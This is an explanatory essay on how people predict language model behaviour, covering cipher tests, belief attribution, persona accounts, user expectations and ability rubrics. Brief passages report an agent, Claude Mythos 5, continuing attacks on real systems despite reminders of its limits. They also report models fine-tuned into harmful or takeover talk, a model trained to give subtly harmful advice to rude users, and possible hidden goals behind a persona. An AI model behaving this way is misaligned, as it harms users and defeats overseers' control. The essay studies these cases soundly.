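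Narayanan is right that a few striking examples don't establish a law. Testing the paradox would require drawing tasks at random, perhaps from a catalogue of occupations, and comparing how difficult they are for people and for machines. His point about attention may also explain some of the recent progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that models that are better at coding are usually better with robots, but that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, believes that the developers trained them specifically for robots, though it can't confirm this. Attention can't be the only explanation, since many companies have worked on robot hands for decades.

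The gap is closing quickly. On five sets of tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds at least four times out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. On one set of real robots, the best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each task it completes takes about half an hour and costs about $115. In another year, it would finish about nine in ten if the pace since September continued, or about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. Three months of data are not enough to choose between those forecasts, especially as the recent jump came mostly from two models released eight days apart.

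## Predicting what a language model will do

Someone who has seen a chatbot solve one problem often has to guess whether it will solve the next. Suppose it has decoded a message in a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the next message uses a shift of 12. Anyone who understands the cipher will find the two about equally easy. There are at least four ways to predict how the chatbot will do, and they lead to different expectations.

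| Way of predicting | Starting point | Expectation for a shift of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Design stance | What training rewarded | More errors, because this shift is much rarer on the web |
| Intentional stance | The chatbot's apparent beliefs and desires | A correct answer, because it seems to know the method and want to help |
| Character | The kind of figure that training has led it to imitate | A willing attempt, and an admission if it can't do it |
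| Ordinary human expectation | What a person who managed the first message could do | A correct answer |

In 2023 researchers gave GPT-4 both versions. With a shift of 13, it correctly answered "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for the same sentence. Only the design stance gave the right prediction. But the design stance is less helpful for predicting what a chatbot will tell people and how it will behave, which they also want to know.

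### What training rewarded

The cipher test comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which takes its approach from biology. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so it needs an excellent memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried seeds. Similarly, one can ask what problem a language model developed to solve, which in 2023 was mostly predicting the next token of internet text.

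McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better at common tasks than at equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer was likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. GPT-4 decoded 51% of cipher messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words but only 13% when it was an improbable one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

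Bayes' rule helps to explain the cipher results. If $c$ is the coded text and $m$ a possible message, then

$$P(m \mid c) \propto P(c \mid m)\,P(m)$$

For a system that applies the shift reliably, $P(c \mid m)$ is 1 for the right message and 0 for every other, so it doesn't matter how likely the message is as English. A system that is unsure of some letters has several candidates left, and $P(m)$ favours the most ordinary one. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse fits this explanation. Its first four words have the right lengths, and one of them is correct, but the rest is just fluent English. Such errors are hard to spot because they look plausible.

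A year later, the same group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model decoded 92% of the cipher messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. The difference in performance between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. For example, when the words in a list all began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words as accurately as from the first letters, but used far more tokens to do so.

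McCoy and colleagues think these results fit their approach, because o1's training had rewarded reasoning and probably also next-word prediction. This is reasonable, but it shows a weakness in the approach, because someone who knows that two kinds of training shaped a model can explain good results by one and bad results by the other. To predict the results, she would need to know how much each kind contributed on that task, and developers rarely publish enough to work that out.

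Both models are old, and a current agent could avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode the message. But training still affects newer models in similar ways. In 2026, several models answered riddles as if they still had a trick after it had been removed, and the distance to a car wash influenced their advice on whether to walk there.

### Beliefs about Balzac

From the design stance, we can predict that a chatbot will give a suitable answer, but often not which answer. Frankish compares this to dealing with a chatbot trained in a language one can't read. He thinks we can predict the content of a chatbot's replies only from the intentional stance.

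For example, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac had married. It said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride had been, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, had married. ChatGPT replied that Balzac hadn't been in Rome, that the bride had been in Berdychiv too, and that Sally should go there. We could have predicted the gist of all these replies by assuming that ChatGPT believed Balzac had married in Berdychiv.

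The example is a tribute to Dennett, who used the same fact to illustrate what he called an opinion. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads the fact aloud from a newspaper. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would have bet on it in a quiz, though without much conviction. Someone can hold such an opinion without knowing who Balzac was. Frankish thinks a chatbot's beliefs are similar, since they guide only what it says and may involve little understanding.

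The conversation is weaker evidence of a lasting belief than it seems, because once ChatGPT had named Berdychiv, the name was in its context and it could answer the later questions from there. A stricter test would put each question in a new conversation. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4 with facts about celebrities. When they asked for the name of a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it answered correctly 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. A person who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually answer both questions. So the intentional stance works well within a conversation, but a belief that predicts one answer may not predict another in a new conversation.

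### Is the chat game enough?

Beliefs alone don't lead to action, so Frankish also needed to attribute a desire to ChatGPT. He didn't think it wanted to inform him. Under the intentional stance, we credit a system with the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he saw no need that a language model could meet by informing anyone. A chess computer doesn't need company or excitement either, but we can predict its moves just by assuming that it wants to play chess.

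Frankish concluded that a chatbot wants only to play what he calls the chat game. The game has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules temporarily, for example by requiring verse. He rejected the idea that the chatbot wants to predict the next word. To predict its replies from that desire, we would have to credit it with extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words, which would be no easier than using the design stance.

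*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that chatbots want to communicate. The reward models that shape their replies track the combined preferences of many paid raters, not the attitudes of the person in the conversation. A chatbot could therefore learn to produce explanations that people generally like without aiming to make that person understand.

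Frankish considers whether people might be playing the chat game too. He grants that this could be the best interpretation if we had only their words. But people's words fit together with everything else they do, and we have to attribute many more desires to them to make sense of the whole pattern. By the same reasoning, we have to attribute more desires to agents than to chatbots. An agent fixing a program edits files, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. We can predict its next attempt by assuming that it wants the tests to pass, but not by assuming that it wants to be good at conversation.

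*AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar case about an agent that plans a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. The agent is disposed to do whatever would make the party a success, given what it has observed. On Dennett's view of desires, this is good evidence that it wants the party to succeed. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether language models have robust dispositions to act, which they consider necessary for beliefs and desires. An agent that keeps finding new ways around an obstacle is better evidence of such dispositions than one that answers a question about Balzac.

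Frankish could reply that an agent is only playing a larger game, in which its single desire is to carry out its current instructions. That would cover most of what agents do. It doesn't fit Claude Mythos 5 so well, because the model often went on attacking real systems despite a recent reminder. We could say that it wanted to finish the attack more than to respect the limits, but we still couldn't predict how quickly a reminder would stop working.

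The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman deny that such desires are only a useful way of speaking. They hold that tectonic plates exist if the best theory in geology includes them, and that it includes them if they help to explain the geological evidence. In the same way, beliefs and desires exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. If they are right, what an agent really wants depends only on which desires we need to explain and predict what it does over many tasks. A desire that helps with only one task may not be worth including in the theory.

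Lederman also applied this view to new names. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that text generated by a language model may inherit its meaning from what people wrote, much as a photocopy does. But if the model invents a name for something new, there is no earlier use of the name for it to inherit meaning from. One explanation for how the name refers to the thing is that the model intends it to. The model may not need a rich mind for this, because on this view even very simple creatures can have beliefs and intentions.

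### The assistant as a character

Another possibility is that the beliefs and desires belong to a character, which the language model plays much as an actor would. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed a version of this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A chatbot can claim to have thought of an object without having picked one, and just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. They think a chatbot likewise never commits to a single role, and keeps open a range of roles that would fit the conversation so far.

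This leads to a prediction that the intentional stance doesn't. If a user stops the game after ten questions and asks for the object, then returns to the same point and asks again, the object may be different each time. A person who had thought of a teapot would say "teapot" both times. Newer models may also give the same answer both times if they first write down the object in reasoning that stays in their context.

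Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because it has to predict what all sorts of people write. Further training then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. To predict the effect of training on a given reply to a prompt, they ask what sort of character would reply that way. They expect the training to make the assistant more like that character in other ways too.

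This explains some surprising experimental results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began to write that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to write that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Someone who considered only which outputs training had rewarded would not have predicted either result.

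The best evidence for the character account comes from changing the request while keeping the code the same. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code during training, the model doesn't become harmful in other ways. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions, whereas one who does so secretly is probably malicious. The character account also explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. Research on the inside of networks offers some support too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that base models represent the emotions in a text as well as chat-tuned models do, so chat training doesn't seem to create this ability.

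*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests the limits of the character account. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one human advises another. In 100 of the stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. When trained only on harmless stories, it gave harmful advice to rude users less than 1% of the time.

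This result may conflict with the account by Marks and colleagues. Writing a story about a vengeful adviser on request doesn't show that the writer is vengeful, so under that account the assistant's character should have stayed the same. On the other hand, the chatbot picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. In one experiment, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The chatbot then mostly talked about bees. It also learned more from characters connected with Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical ones connected with less prestigious universities, although the universities played no part in the stories.

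Thinking of a chatbot as a certain kind of person helps predict what it will pick up from training, even if the original account of how this happens needs changing. It helps much less in predicting skill. Going by the assistant character it portrayed, GPT-4 should have admitted that it couldn't decode the cipher, but it confidently gave a wrong answer. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the character explains everything a model does, or whether the network has goals of its own hidden behind the character. If the network has such goals, knowing the character would not be enough to predict what the model will do when they conflict with it.

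### What people infer from one answer

Most users have no theory about chatbots. They see a chatbot answer one question and draw conclusions about how it will answer others, as they would with a person. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these inferences by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how it had answered another question, and letting them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task.

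Most randomly chosen pairs of questions made no difference to people's estimates, so the researchers focused on pairs likely to matter. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. By its estimates, people were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

These inferences matter because they affect which questions people give to a model. Let $t(x, f(x))$ be 1 if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x \mid f)$ be the share of its work that consists of question $x$. Its success rate in use is then

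$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

A better model can have a lower success rate. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user has noticed this and gives it only arithmetic, so it gets everything right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user reasonably assumes that it can do all three and gives it equal amounts of each, so it gets a third of its work wrong.

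The survey found real cases of this kind, in which people who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answer one question correctly became more confident about a second question that it got wrong. In one case, the model worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of which footballers had swapped positions but got a nearly identical problem wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models by how well they matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched them best for users who would rely on a model if they were more than 50% confident in it, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For users who required 99% confidence, because a mistake would be very serious, it came last with 0.379. The best score at that level was 0.392, from a much smaller model, so the differences were slight. The scores also relied on predictions of what people would expect. Still, the results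 show that a more capable model isn't automatically easier to use safely. People may have learned more about chatbots' odd strengths since 2024.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

A more systematic method is to rate each task by the abilities it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions, and the researchers recorded how 15 models answered them.

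The results give each model a profile of abilities. An ability of 4 on a scale means that the model succeeds on about half of the questions at level 4. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail at a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale, even though its total ability is higher than the total demand. One scale rates how unusual a question is, so the method can also account for McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do worse with a shift of 12 than a shift of 13, which requires the same reasoning but is more familiar.

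The researchers trained a simple statistical program to forecast which questions the model would answer correctly, using the ratings and a separate estimate of how easy each answer was to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the questions. The table shows the chance that each program gave a higher forecast to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random forecasts would score 0.5.

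| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New sets of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of what the question demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted no better than a language model that had read the questions. Their advantage grew as the tasks became less familiar, which is when forecasts are most needed. The probabilities were fairly accurate, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new sets of tests.

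But the forecasts got worse on new sets of tests, especially for reasoning models, the kind that people now use most. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues blame the larger drop partly on a shortage of very hard questions. Their tests also included few tasks in which a model has to act and adapt, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for agents.

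### Hard tasks as evidence about easy ones

With people, success on a hard task is often strong evidence about an easier one. Students learn calculus with one variable before calculus with several, and they use the first whenever they do the second. How strong the evidence is depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{success on the hard task} \mid \text{can do the easy one})}{P(\text{success on the hard task} \mid \text{cannot do the easy one})}$$

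For a student, the denominator is close to zero, so the ratio is very large. A language model may have learned the two tasks from separate examples. If so, it could succeed at the hard task nearly as often when it can't do the easy one as when it can, and the ratio would be close to 1.

Suppose we are 80% confident that a system can do the easy task, or odds of 4 to 1. If the likelihood ratio is 100, success on the hard task raises the odds to 400 to 1, or 99.8%. If the ratio is 2, they rise only to 8 to 1, or 89%. That is still some evidence, and better models tend to be better at most things, but it isn't enough for work in which a mistake would have serious consequences.

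The ratio should be higher when one mechanism does both tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features to add two numbers and to predict the year of a journal volume, so success at one is good evidence about the other. This is why comprehension makes a system easier to predict. Someone who knows that a model has grasped a general method can rely on it in untested cases, but past success alone is much weaker evidence about cases unlike those the model has met.

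Testing the easy task directly is safer. A company that wants a chatbot to process invoices should try it on old invoices with known answers rather than rely on its having passed an accountancy exam. Thirty correct invoices in a row would be encouraging, but the true error rate could still be almost 10%, because a small sample can miss infrequent errors. The company should also include unusual invoices, such as refunds and bills in foreign currencies, and count the errors on them separately. If the chatbot gets those wrong more often, an employee can check them by hand while the chatbot handles the rest.
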